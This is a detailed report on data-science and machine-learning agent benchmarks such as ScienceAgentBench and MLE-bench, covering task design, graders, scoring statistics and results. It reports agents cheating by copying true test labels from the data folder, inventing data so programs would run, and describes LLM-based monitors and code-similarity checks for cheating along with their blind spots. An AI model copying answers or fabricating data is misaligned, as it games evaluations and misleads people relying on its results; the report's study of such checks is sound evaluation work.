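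Nie and colleagues also tested whether agents needed the data by giving models the questions from three older benchmarks without the files. On average, accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. Models could answer many questions from general knowledge, from memory or by guessing. Guessing is easier on QRData because some of its questions are multiple choice. Nie and colleagues then removed every question that at least three of five models had answered correctly without the files.

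### LongDS-Bench: sessions of 33 requests

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to DSEval's linked sessions. Its 68 sessions, built from Kaggle notebooks, contain 2,225 requests, an average of 33 per session. The coding agent Codex drafted most of the sessions, and people with graduate training reviewed them. The agent being tested works in one kernel throughout, and nobody corrects its variables between requests.

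The user often changes direction. In a 36-request session about Netflix, the agent ranks countries as possible markets. At request 18 the user wants to see the effect of a different cutoff for what counts as a long film, but only for that answer. At request 24 the user asks about the latest top markets using the scores from request 12, which a penalty later changed. An agent that overwrote the old scores has to work out how to rebuild them.

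The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro grades each answer against a reference answer. In a blind check, people agreed with its grades 93% of the time. As in DABstep, damaging a table doesn't lower an agent's score unless it makes a later answer wrong.

In the May 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 48.45%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.56%, Kimi K2.6 with 39.72% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 31.97%. A stronger harness helped only a little. On a sample of the sessions, Codex scored 4.38 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the standard harness.

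Accuracy was nearly 47 points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first, partly because errors carried forward. When Xu and colleagues classified the wrong answers, the most common type of error specific to long sessions was a step that was correct in itself but started from an earlier wrong result. The agents also did less work per request as a session went on, so they had fewer chances to notice mistakes.

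But later requests also tend to be harder, because they combine more earlier results. DSEval can separate this effect from that of earlier mistakes by running the same request with and without a correct starting state. LongDS-Bench has no such comparison, so readers can't tell from its scores how many late requests the agents would have failed even from a correct starting state.

Xu and colleagues tried clearing the kernel once during each session, which forced the agent to rebuild its variables from the conversation. They grouped the sessions by their scores without clearing. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in sessions with low or middling scores and fell sharply in those with high scores. They suggest that clearing removes corrupted variables in bad sessions and useful ones in good sessions. Chance could produce some of the same pattern, though, because they measured the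 change from the same scores they used to group the sessions. A session that did badly partly through bad luck would tend to improve on a second run even without clearing, and a lucky one would tend to get worse. Running the sessions again without clearing the kernel would show how much of the change is luck.

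## ScienceAgentBench: rebuilding analyses from published papers

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from code that scientists released with peer-reviewed papers, whereas DSEval's builders had GPT-4 draft many of the reference answers and then corrected them by hand. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from 44 papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The agent gets an instruction and a dataset, and has to write a program that reproduces one part of the original work, such as training a model, calculating a statistic or drawing a map.

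Every task ends in a single, self-contained Python file. Chen and colleagues chose this format because they can check a program by running it and a scientist could use it without changes. They had in mind scientists who can write such code but want to save the hours it takes. A trained person needed at least 2.5 to 3 hours per task just to adapt the published code.

Chen and colleagues narrowed the benchmark by leaving out papers with code in R, Stata or Matlab. They also kept only programs that finish within ten minutes, so the benchmark has few tasks with very large datasets or elaborate methods.

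### Choosing and checking the tasks

Nine graduate students collected 110 tasks and dropped four that ran too long or were too hard to set up. For each remaining task, they revised the published code into a reference program, wrote the instruction, and wrote a script to grade the output.

Nine subject experts, from senior PhD students to professors, then filled in a questionnaire on whether each task was a realistic part of work in their field and whether the instruction described the program accurately. They also supplied up to three pieces of background knowledge per task, such as a formula or the name of a suitable software tool. Chen and colleagues then revised 41 instructions and removed three tasks. Finally, the students reran tasks that others had prepared, corrected 29 of them and dropped one because its result varied too much between runs.

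### A drug-toxicity task from start to grade

One chemistry task uses ClinTox, a dataset of drugs. The agent must train a single model to predict both whether a drug is toxic and whether the US Food and Drug Administration approved it. It must save the predicted probabilities for the test drugs in a CSV file with a specified name, alongside each drug's SMILES string, which represents its molecular structure as text.

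The agent also gets the layout of the data folder and a preview of the files. In half of the experiments, it gets the experts' notes too. For ClinTox, these notes explain what the dataset contains and recommend using the Python library DeepChem to describe each molecule by its fingerprint, a list of the small substructures in it. The agent never sees the reference program.

The grader starts from an environment with seven common packages, scans the agent's program for any others it uses, and installs them. It then runs the program, looks for the CSV file, and compares the predictions with the true labels. The program passes if its AUC is at least 0.77. Chen and colleagues set this threshold by running the reference program five times, and it reached 0.77 every time.

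A pass therefore means that the agent matched the reference result, even if it used a different method, such as a random forest where the scientists used a neural network. An agent that builds a much better model gets no extra credit. By contrast, FrontisAI's *NatureBench*, which has 90 tasks from Nature-family papers, also counts how often agents beat the published result.

Other tasks have other criteria. In one, the agent ranks antiviral drugs by how strongly they should bind to a COVID-19 target, and its top five must match the reference top five. In another, it uses motion-sensor data to calculate when a person fell asleep and woke up, and each value must be close to the reference value.

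### Four measures

The *valid execution rate* is the share of programs that run without an error and save their output under the right name, even if that output is an empty figure. The *success rate* is the share whose output also meets the task's criteria, so a program that crashes on its last line fails both measures. *Cost* is the average amount paid to the model's provider per task.

The fourth measure, *CodeBERTScore*, compares the text of the agent's program with that of the reference program. A language model turns each piece of code into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and the score reflects how closely the two programs' lists match. Chen and colleagues set the score to 100% whenever the agent's program succeeds, since a good solution can look quite different from the reference.

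This rule makes the average similarity scores misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its best set-up without expert notes, succeeded on 32.4% of tasks and had an average similarity of 86.4%. If successes count as 100%, its failures must average (86.4 − 32.4) / 0.676, or about 80%. Llama 3.1 405B, in its simplest set-up, succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks and had an average similarity of 79.4%, so its failures average about 79%. The same calculation gives between 78.6% and 80.5% for all six models in the two simpler harnesses. Nearly all the variation in average similarity in those harnesses comes from the success rate, so the similarity score adds almost no further information.

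Human ratings were more informative about failures. Two of the benchmark's builders rated 102 programs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet against task-specific lists of steps, without knowing which programs had succeeded. Nearly all the successful programs got full marks for loading the data, while a quarter of the failed ones scored below 50 out of 100. Successful programs also did better at processing the data. The two groups looked the same on formatting and saving the output.

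### When a model grades the figure

If the output is a figure, GPT-4o compares it with the reference figure and scores its quality three times, and the grader averages the scores. In a task about gaps in Toronto's fire station coverage, for example, the average has to be at least 60.

GPT-4o grades the figure without checking the calculation behind it. If an agent makes a small error in the distances, its map may still look enough like the reference to pass. A correct map with different colours or a different scale may look less similar and fail. Even the human raters disagreed somewhat about colours, scales and labels. Averaging three replies reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias towards figures that resemble the reference.

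Chen and colleagues relied on earlier work that found reasonable agreement between GPT-4o and human raters, and they acknowledge that the method is imperfect. Whether a figure meets the threshold also depends on which model judges it, because a newer model might score the same figure higher or lower.

*K-Bench* (2026) had three model judges grade agents' work on 178 scientific requests. The share of runs judged fully successful was 19.2% when all three judges had to agree, 40.1% when a majority did, and 54.1% when one was enough. The tasks weren't specifically about figures, but the results show how much a success rate can vary when it depends on a model's opinion.

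### Memorised code and copied labels

In early tests, Chen and colleagues saw agents cheat on tasks that involve training a model. An agent might read the true test labels from the data folder and submit them as its predictions. For these tasks, the researchers re-split the data and replaced the test labels with dummy values such as −1, so an agent that copies the labels now fails.

The other concern was memorised code, because the original datasets and programs are public. Many scientific libraries can download a well-known dataset with one command, which a model may have seen in training. Chen and colleagues therefore removed five random examples from each test set, unless doing so would have damaged the data, for instance by leaving a hole in a map. A program that loads the public version of an altered dataset predicts results for the wrong set of examples and fails.

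Neither step stops a model trained on the published analysis from reproducing its code and running it on the files in the workspace. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined one ScienceAgentBench set-up for three risks: that models had been trained on the answers, that agents could look them up during a run, and that the harness revealed them. They rated all three risks as partly open but found no case in which answers had leaked.

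### Three harnesses in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested the models in three harnesses. With *direct prompting*, the model writes the program once and never runs it. With *self-debug*, the harness runs the program and returns the output, and the model revises its code until it stops making changes or runs out of turns. *OpenHands CodeAct* is a general-purpose agent with a shell, a Python interpreter and a web browser.

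They ran every task three times and, in their main results, kept the best run. A scientist with a new problem couldn't choose this way, because it takes the grader to identify the best run. The averages for a single run are a better guide to what a user would get. These are the results without expert notes:

| Model | Harness | Solved in at least one of three runs | Average for one run | Average cost per task and run |
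|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct prompting | 11.8% | 7.5% | $0.01 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 19.6% | 13.1% | $1.09 |
| GPT-4o | Self-debug | 22.6% | 14.7% | $0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct prompting | 17.7% | 11.8% | $0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | 21.6% | 14.1% | $1.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Self-debug | 32.4% | 22.9% | $0.07 |
| o1-preview | Direct prompting | 34.3% | 23.9% | $0.24 |
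| o1-preview | Self-debug | 42.2% | 27.1% | $0.70 |

Letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet run its code and see the errors, a setup called self-debug, almost doubled its success rate. Giving it the much larger set of tools in OpenHands helped far less and cost about 17 times as much as self-debug. Part of the reason was the way OpenHands had models edit files. In 23 of 50 failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, Claude struggled with the special editing commands, sometimes repeating the same command many times. A newer model might not have this problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether a large set of tools helps agents today.

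Many runs failed without crashing. In about 30 of the 50 failed runs examined for each harness, the agent needed to reason better or check its own work better. When an agent couldn't load the real data, it sometimes made up data so that the program would run. When it couldn't get a specialised neural network working, it sometimes used a simpler one that performed too badly to pass. Around ten more runs per harness failed because of trouble installing scientific software.

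The experts' notes had mixed effects. With self-debug, they raised Claude's average for one run from 22.9% to 27.8% but o1-preview's only from 27.1% to 27.8%, so the more expensive model lost its advantage. With direct prompting, o1-preview's average fell from 23.9% to 18.3%. Chen and colleagues explain that the notes often recommend specialised tools, and the models used these incorrectly or invented commands for them. Without the notes, a model would choose a more familiar library and at least produce a program that ran.

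### Princeton's leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared system for running agents on several benchmarks under the same conditions. In its *ScienceAgentBench* table, OpenAI's o3 with self-debug ranks first at 33.33%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 30.39% each. The o3 run cost $11.69 for all 102 tasks, or about 11 cents per task.

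Each of these scores comes from one run, so the fair comparison is with o1-preview's average of 27.1%, which o3 beat, rather than with the 42.2% from 2024. The order at the top means little because first and second place are only three tasks apart, or about three percentage points. With 102 tasks, a score of about a third has a standard error of nearly five points.

The gaps between entries for the same model are much larger. A second entry for o3 scored 9.80% and cost $31.08. GPT-4.1 scored 24.51% in one entry and 6.86% in another, and DeepSeek V3 scored 15.69% in one and 0.98% in another. The most likely reason for these gaps is the harness, though the table doesn't list it for every entry. In all three pairs, the lower-scoring entry cost more.

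The newest models in the table date from August 2025. Princeton University's *HAL* site has since paused adding models, so its scores don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

### Twelve faulty tasks

The experts checked whether the tasks were realistic, but a realistic task can still have an instruction that contradicts its grading script. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for such contradictions. For each task, they gave a model the instruction, the reference program, the grading script and details of the software environment, and asked it to compare them. In some runs they also included a program an agent had written, because a reasonable solution that fails can reveal a fault in the grading script.

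This revealed 12 faults that the benchmark's original authors confirmed. In the task on ranking antiviral drugs, agents are told to give SMILES strings, but the grading script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. In a task on heart recordings, the instruction names one input file and the reference program reads another. Faults in other tasks include a reference program that calculates the wrong deforestation rate, a requirement that no agent can meet, and a wrong output path.

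Claude Opus 4.6 found ten of the 12 known faults without seeing any agent's program, and using all five models on the whole benchmark cost less than $23 in total. However, the list of known faults came from the same audit, so it may be incomplete, and the models' success rate may be overstated.

The faults can't explain most of the low scores. Even if they had caused o3 to fail all 12 affected tasks, correcting them would raise its score only from 34 tasks to 46, or 45%.

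In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired the 12 tasks and tested small open models on both versions of the benchmark. Tu and colleagues cite the higher scores as a sign that the repairs let correct solutions pass. Some of those increases may come from counting fewer tasks. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 19.6% of the original benchmark in at least one of three runs and 20.0% of the repaired one. The first figure is 20 out of 102 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 102 gives 20.0%, but 20 out of 100 does, in which case the model solved no more tasks than before. After extra training, the same model scored 27.4% on the original benchmark and 28.4% on the repaired one, a gain of one task.

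Moussa and colleagues also tried having a language model write the grading scripts. People had spent 175 hours writing and checking scripts for 50 tasks. The model's scripts agreed with the human-written ones on 87.5% of 424 solutions, only slightly more than the 86.1% agreement that rejecting every solution would have produced. They rejected 91.0% of the solutions that failed the human-written scripts, but also 33.9% of those that passed.

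### Terminal-Bench-Science

Published papers are a convenient source of tasks, but they may be in models' training data. Terminal-Bench-Science, which a group led by Stanford University released in August 2026, uses tasks that researchers contribute from their own work. According to the announcement by Terminal-Bench, the project it grew out of, 70 of the contributors' 920 proposals became tasks. Nineteen are in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences.

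The tasks are more varied than those in ScienceAgentBench. The agent can submit an analysis, a simulation, a mathematical proof or a set of data files, and it doesn't have to put everything into one program. A test written for each task checks the result. In one task, the agent uses satellite images and an expert's written rules to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained.

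The project also does more to prevent shortcuts. Before accepting a task, reviewers run the reference solution, leading agents, and an agent that tries to cheat. Grading happens in a separate environment from the agent's.

At release, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. These figures are averages over three attempts at every task. Models released in September did far better. The *Terminal-Bench-Science* page from Snorkel AI, a sponsor of the project, lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.4% on the mathematical tasks, but 59.6% in the life sciences and 58.8% in the physical sciences. Its runs cost $4,997, or about $71 per task.

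The page gives a margin of about three points for both leaders. That is the standard error if all 210 attempts are independent, but three attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The uncertainty about how the models would do on similar new tasks is therefore larger, up to nearly six points, so the 4.8-point gap isn't enough to show which model is better.

The low scores at release were partly deliberate. Reviewers used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty and rejected tasks that the best models of the time could solve easily. A task that Opus 5 happened to be good at was less likely to be accepted, but tasks weren't filtered this way for later models. This somewhat exaggerates the improvement but probably doesn't account for most of it, because Fable 5, which wasn't used to set the difficulty, also scored only 21.4%. Contributors built the tasks in public on GitHub,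 so later models could also have seen some of them in training.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders. They ran a task's reference solution, then made versions that should fail, for example by doing nothing, stopping the solution halfway or corrupting one output file. A sound grader accepts the reference solution, rejects the failing versions, and gives the same results when run again. They kept 39 tasks whose graders they trusted enough to use in their own experiments. The excluded tasks aren't necessarily faulty, since the team also dropped any task whose reference solution didn't work in their environment.

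## MLE-bench: 75 Kaggle competitions in a container

An agent in MLE-bench gets a competition's description and data and has to write the whole solution itself. In most MLAgentBench tasks, by contrast, the agent starts from a working script, and in ScienceAgentBench it tries to match a published result. An agent succeeds in MLE-bench if its score would have won a medal against the teams that entered the original competition. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024. In December 2025, OpenAI was still running 30 of its tasks on new models as one of several tests of whether they could do the work of a research engineer.

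### From 5,673 competitions to 75

Chan and colleagues began with the 5,673 completed competitions in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle. Dropping Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, left 586. They reviewed these by hand, and at least two engineers screened each competition in the final set.

To be included in MLE-bench, a competition had to call for skills that machine-learning engineers use now, and its description had to be clear enough to work from without reading the discussion forum. Practical criteria included a metric that a local program can compute, a CSV file as the final answer, and a licence that allows reuse. To reduce contamination, MLE-bench avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

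The training and test data also had to come from the same distribution, because Chan and colleagues planned to cut new test sets out of the old training data. This rule would exclude contests like the Reddit one that Jin and colleagues describe, where the test data contain new rules. MLE-bench therefore mostly leaves out a kind of problem that is common in practice and in which choosing validation data well matters most.

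The final set has 75 competitions, with total prize money of $1,948,016, an average of about $26,000 per competition. Seven more form a development set, so that developers can improve an agent without tuning it to the test tasks.

Chan and colleagues also gave each competition a complexity level, based on how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. The 22 Low competitions would take under two hours, the 38 Medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 High ones more than ten. Winning a medal also depends on how good the other entrants were, so it can be hard even in a Low competition.

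### New test sets and new graders

MLE-bench uses the original test set for the few competitions whose test labels Kaggle or the organisers had published. For most of the others, Chan and colleagues moved a random tenth of the labelled training data into a new test set, except where that made no sense. In a competition about lung disease, they moved whole patients so that no patient is in both sets. For a task on predicting what H&M customers will buy, they used the last seven days of sales. The New York taxi competition has 55 million training rides but only 9,914 rides in its original test set, so they made the new test set the same size as the original.

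Some of the new test sets are tiny. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 64 test recordings for a 2013 competition on recognising birds by sound, while the original test set had 323. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an agent's score there is up to 2.2 times as noisy as a human team's. A kidney-imaging task has three test images. The Vesuvius Challenge, about finding ink in ancient scrolls, had only three labelled samples, so the agent trains on two and the grader scores it on the third.

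Running an agent many times averages out the variation between its runs, but it doesn't solve this problem, because every run is tested on the same 64 recordings or the same piece of scroll. If that piece happens to be easy, every agent's score will be too high.

Comparing the sample submissions' scores on the old and new test sets is a fairly weak check. These submissions often repeat one dummy prediction in every row, so similar scores mainly show that the two sets have a similar mix of answers, but the images in one set could still be harder than in the other. Chan and colleagues also report that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard, which is better evidence.

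MLE-bench has a local grader for each competition's metric and copies of the private leaderboards saved between May and August 2024. Its format checker runs the same grader but returns only a confirmation or an error message, so an agent has to judge its progress from validation data it sets aside itself.

### The container, the rules and the checks for cheating

Each run takes place in a Docker container with Ubuntu 20.04 and common Python packages. In the original experiments, the container ran on the A10 machine described earlier, which had about 4 TB of disk space. The prompt specified the hardware and the 24-hour limit, and the harness added the remaining time and number of steps at each turn.

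The ban on labelling test examples by hand also stops a language model from writing down test labels it has memorised from Kaggle. Chan and colleagues enforce this and their other rules with a program that uses GPT-4o mini to check the records of a run for whether the agent wrote the predictions by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to access off-limits data or code.

GPT-4o mini flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning submissions by OpenAI's o1-preview as handwritten, but people who read the flagged runs found that every flag was a false alarm. They didn't read the other runs, so they couldn't have found violations that GPT-4o mini missed.

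A second program, Dolos, looks for copied code by comparing the agent's code with the 50 top public notebooks for the competition. It turns each file into a sequence of symbols that ignores variable and function names, so renaming them doesn't hide a copy. It then fingerprints stretches of 23 symbols and measures what share of the fingerprints two files have in common. Chan and colleagues disqualify a submission if the similarity exceeds 60%, and they review it by hand. None of the medal-winning submissions they checked exceeded that level.

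Dolos can't detect a borrowed idea. If an agent knew which models a winning team had combined and wrote its own code to do the same, its similarity score would be low. The language models behind the agents may have learned such ideas in training, although Chan and colleagues found no sign that this raised GPT-4o's scores overall.

### What it takes to win a medal

The main result is the any-medal rate, the share of runs that would have earned at least bronze. The thresholds are Kaggle's own and depend on the number of teams:

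| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, ranks 1 to 13 earn gold (10 plus 0.2% of 1,500), ranks 14 to 75 earn silver (the rest of the top 5%), and ranks 76 to 150 earn bronze (the rest of the top 10%). Ko and colleagues explain that the extra 0.2% is rounded down, so with 1,499 teams there would be only 12 gold medals.

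Chan and colleagues say the thresholds vary so that a medal reflects a similar achievement whatever the size of the competition, but this is only roughly true. The top 100 teams earn a medal whether 250 or 1,000 teams enter, which is 40% of the smaller field and 10% of the larger. An agent that beats 70% of human teams would therefore win a medal in the smaller competition but not in the larger one.

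The tasks differ widely in how much an agent must beat the median team by to win a medal. *MLZero* (2025) lists the medal thresholds for some of the Low competitions. In the bird-recording task, the median team scored 0.8657 and bronze starts at 0.8737, so an agent slightly better than the typical entrant wins a medal, and with 64 recordings, luck could easily decide the result. In a dog-breed identification competition, where lower scores are better, the median was 0.4721 and bronze requires 0.0460, about a tenth of that.

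The cactus competition is an extreme case. It is among the easiest of the 75 tasks to do well on, but an agent gets gold for a perfect score and no medal for anything less. A competition of its size would normally have 122 medals, and the 150 perfect scores take up all those places. Ko and colleagues point out that an AUC of 0.99996 ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal.

### The 2024 results

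Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in three harnesses, then tested three other models in AIDE, the best of the three. The company Weco AI built AIDE for Kaggle-style tasks, and it keeps a tree of candidate solutions to debug and improve. The other two harnesses, OpenHands and MLAB (the research agent from MLAgentBench), are general-purpose. The last column below divides the any-medal rate by the valid-submission rate.

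| Harness | Backbone | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal | Medals per 100 valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% | 20 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 16 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% | 15 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 11 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 8 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2 |

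These results are out of date. Jin and colleagues report that the best medal rate had passed 60% by early 2026. But the table is still useful for seeing the components of a medal rate.

With GPT-4o, AIDE won about eleven times as many medals as MLAB but produced only about 1.2 times as many valid submission files, so the difference was mostly in the quality of the predictions. One likely cause is that MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until it reached 24 hours or 500 candidates.

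The comparison between harnesses has some weaknesses. Chan and colleagues set up OpenHands's containers in a way that limited it to 100 GiB of memory. They also repaired the most obvious faults in all three harnesses before the tests, and different repairs could have changed the gaps between their scores. They ran MLAB and OpenHands only three times per competition, or 225 attempts each, so MLAB's 0.8% is about two medals and OpenHands's 4.4% is about ten. AIDE's lead over MLAB is still far too large to be chance.

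The gap between models breaks down differently. In AIDE, o1-preview had 1.9 times the medal rate of GPT-4o. It made 1.5 times as many valid submissions, and each valid submission was about 1.3 times as likely to win a medal. More of its lead therefore came from making more valid submissions than from making better predictions. This split is rough because the additional valid submissions may have come from harder or easier competitions than the rest. GPT-4o also contributed to all four AIDE results, because AIDE used it to read each program's output, whichever model wrote the code.

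o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at Low competitions, 8.8% at Medium and 10.0% at High. The last two are too close to tell apart. It did well in areas such as signal processing and text normalisation, and never won a medal in image segmentation, object detection or forecasting, though some of these categories contain very few competitions. None of the agents had much success on competitions that ended after 2022.

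### Where the runs went wrong

Many agents lost their chance of a medal through mistakes that had little to do with modelling. GPT-4o's submissions were invalid 22% of the time with AIDE, 12% with OpenHands and 32% with MLAB. Even o1-preview's were invalid 16% of the time. The prompt encouraged agents to use the format checker, but they didn't always do so.

Chan and colleagues tried to keep MLAB from stopping early by rewriting the description of its "Final Answer" action to tell the agent to use it only after exhausting every way to improve. MLAB still sometimes finished within minutes. A harness that controls when the run ends, as AIDE does, avoids this problem without relying on the model's judgement.

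Agents in all three harnesses also ran out of memory or disk space, and they rarely planned for running time, although they could see how much time was left. Before starting a job that might run overnight, an engineer would normally time one pass through a small part of the data to estimate how long the whole job will take.

In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Chan and colleagues conclude that it is easy to underestimate a model, because instructions, tools and harnesses all need several rounds of repair before an agent works properly. The 2024 scores are therefore better read as what the models achieved with these setups than as the most they could do.

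### More attempts: pass@k

Chan and colleagues also asked how often an agent would win a medal if it could try each competition several times. They ran o1-preview 16 times per competition and GPT-4o 36 times, and used the measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For one competition, with *n* runs of which *c* won a medal, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. The benchmark's overall figure is the average over the 75 competitions.

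Suppose an agent wins a medal in 4 of its 16 runs at a competition, and *k* is 8. There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to pick eight of the runs. In C(12, 8) = 495 of them, all eight runs come from the 12 failures. The chance of picking no success is therefore 495 / 12,870, or 1/26, so pass@8 is 25/26, or about 96%.

Treating the 25% success rate as exact would give 1 − 0.75⁸, or only 90%. This simpler method gives results that are too low on average, because the success rate is an estimate from 16 runs. Counting groups of actual runs avoids this bias but works only if *k* isn't larger than *n*. Chan and colleagues report results only for *k* up to half of *n*.

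Over the whole benchmark, o1-preview scored 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's score with one.

The increase is smaller than it would be if the medals were spread evenly. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 77% of the time. The actual figure of 34.1% means that o1-preview won medals repeatedly in a minority of competitions and rarely or never in most of the others, where running the same agent again helped little.

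Pass@k counts a success whenever any of k attempts would have won a medal on the hidden test labels. Chan and colleagues defend the measure in their slides by pointing out that, when a task has an automatic metric, people can run many attempts and keep the best. But a user would have to choose using validation scores, which may not identify a medal-winning attempt, so someone who runs eight attempts should expect somewhat less than the pass@8 figure.

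### More time and different hardware

Giving GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours per competition and ten times as many candidate solutions raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Chan and colleagues graded the agent's current best solution every hour. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, then added others slowly and was still making some progress after 80 hours.

The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a solution good enough for a medal with one it wrongly judged to be better. The gain of 3.1 points is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues normally ran each experiment three times, and other three-run experiments with GPT-4o and AIDE had standard errors of one to two points.

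Changing the number of GPUs made no clear difference. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% (standard error 2.0 points) with two. In the records that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU.

A GPU still matters for many of these competitions, because they involve training image models on large datasets, which is very slow without one. GPT-4o probably won its medals mainly in competitions with small datasets or tables, and failed in the others whatever the machine. Stronger agents do benefit from more GPUs. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) got clearly better results when their harness ran eight GPUs in parallel than when it had one.

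### What a full run costs, and the smaller versions

One attempt at all 75 competitions, at 24 hours each, takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, or 75 days on a single machine. Chan and colleagues ran most experiments three times, which takes up to 5,400 GPU-hours. They ran o1-preview 16 times, which would have needed up to 28,800.

Running the language model adds to the cost. For each set of 75 attempts, one per competition, o1-preview with AIDE used 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens, an average of 1.7 million and 200,000 per competition. The datasets take up 3.3 TB.

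Few groups have the resources for this, so many results cover only part of the benchmark. *MLE-bench Lite* consists of the 22 Low competitions, with 158 GB of data. The other common subset, *MLE-bench-30*, comes from OpenAI, which describes it as 30 of the most interesting and diverse tasks among those under 50 GB and under 10 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain what the ten hours measure. They can't be the engineer's time used to set the complexity levels, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the subset has five High competitions, along with five Low and 20 Medium.

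Scores on different versions of MLE-bench aren't comparable. o1-preview with AIDE won medals in 34.3% of attempts on the Lite competitions and 16.9% on the full set. If the tasks in MLE-bench-30 are typical of their levels, the same agent would score about 13% there. A medal rate of one third could therefore come from a 2024 agent on Lite or a much better one on MLE-bench-30.

*AutoMind* (2025) also reports results on a "lite version" of MLE-bench, but this is a different selection from MLE-bench Lite, with 15 tasks that include medium and hard ones.

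### How far agents can be compared with Kaggle teams

The agents did not compete with people for their medals, and Chan and colleagues warn in their slides that comparing them with human teams is "not apples-to-apples". Some differences favour the human teams, and others favour the agents.

Kaggle entrants often have weeks or months to read related research, look closely at the data and try several quite different approaches, while an agent has 24 hours. Entrants can also learn from their public leaderboard scores, but an agent gets no test scores. However, the agent works without breaks and writes code far faster than a person, so the difference in useful work is smaller than the difference in calendar time.

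The teams usually had more labelled data too. In the competition on telling icebergs from ships, agents train on 1,283 images where the teams had 1,604. Occasionally the agent lacks a file that the teams had. The chemistry competition, for example, is missing the molecule structures, which Brilliantov and colleagues put back for their own tests.

The biggest advantage for agents is newer technology. Most of the tasks date from before 2023 and several from 2018 or earlier, as *AutoMind* points out. An agent working on the 2013 bird recordings can use pretrained neural networks and software libraries that nobody had then. Chan and colleagues took this into account when they set the complexity levels, but they couldn't adjust the leaderboards. An agent can beat most of an old leaderboard by applying a method that is now standard.

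Agents also have an advantage in some of Kaggle's "code competitions", where teams submitted a notebook and Kaggle ran it on test data the teams had never seen. MLE-bench gives the agent the test examples without their labels and asks only for a file of predictions. The agent can therefore check, for example, whether the test images are darker than the training images, and adapt its model.

o1-preview's mix of medals suggests that its results didn't look much like those of a good human team. In a competition with 1,500 teams, Kaggle awards 13 gold medals, 62 silver and 75 bronze, so a team with skill around the top tenth would win mostly bronze. o1-preview earned gold in 9.4% of its attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. More than half of its medals were gold, but it scored above the human median in fewer than a third of its attempts.

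Newer tools could explain this, because they would let an agent beat nearly everyone in some old competitions without helping it much in others. Faults that reveal the answers in a few tasks could also contribute, as could crowded leaderboards. In the cactus competition, for example, gold is the only medal an agent can win.

Chan and colleagues note that Kaggle's highest title, Grandmaster, requires five gold medals, among other things, and that o1-preview averaged about seven across the 75 competitions. They add several caveats, including that some of these competitions never awarded medals on Kaggle. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) likewise distinguishes reaching a medal threshold in the benchmark from winning a medal in a live competition.

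Scores also depend on which competitions are chosen. In April 2024, Weco AI announced that AIDE beat more than half of the human entrants in a set of Kaggle competitions the company had selected. Chan and colleagues found that, with the best models available at the time, AIDE would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of attempts at the MLE-bench competitions.

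## Rising medal rates: the model or the harness?

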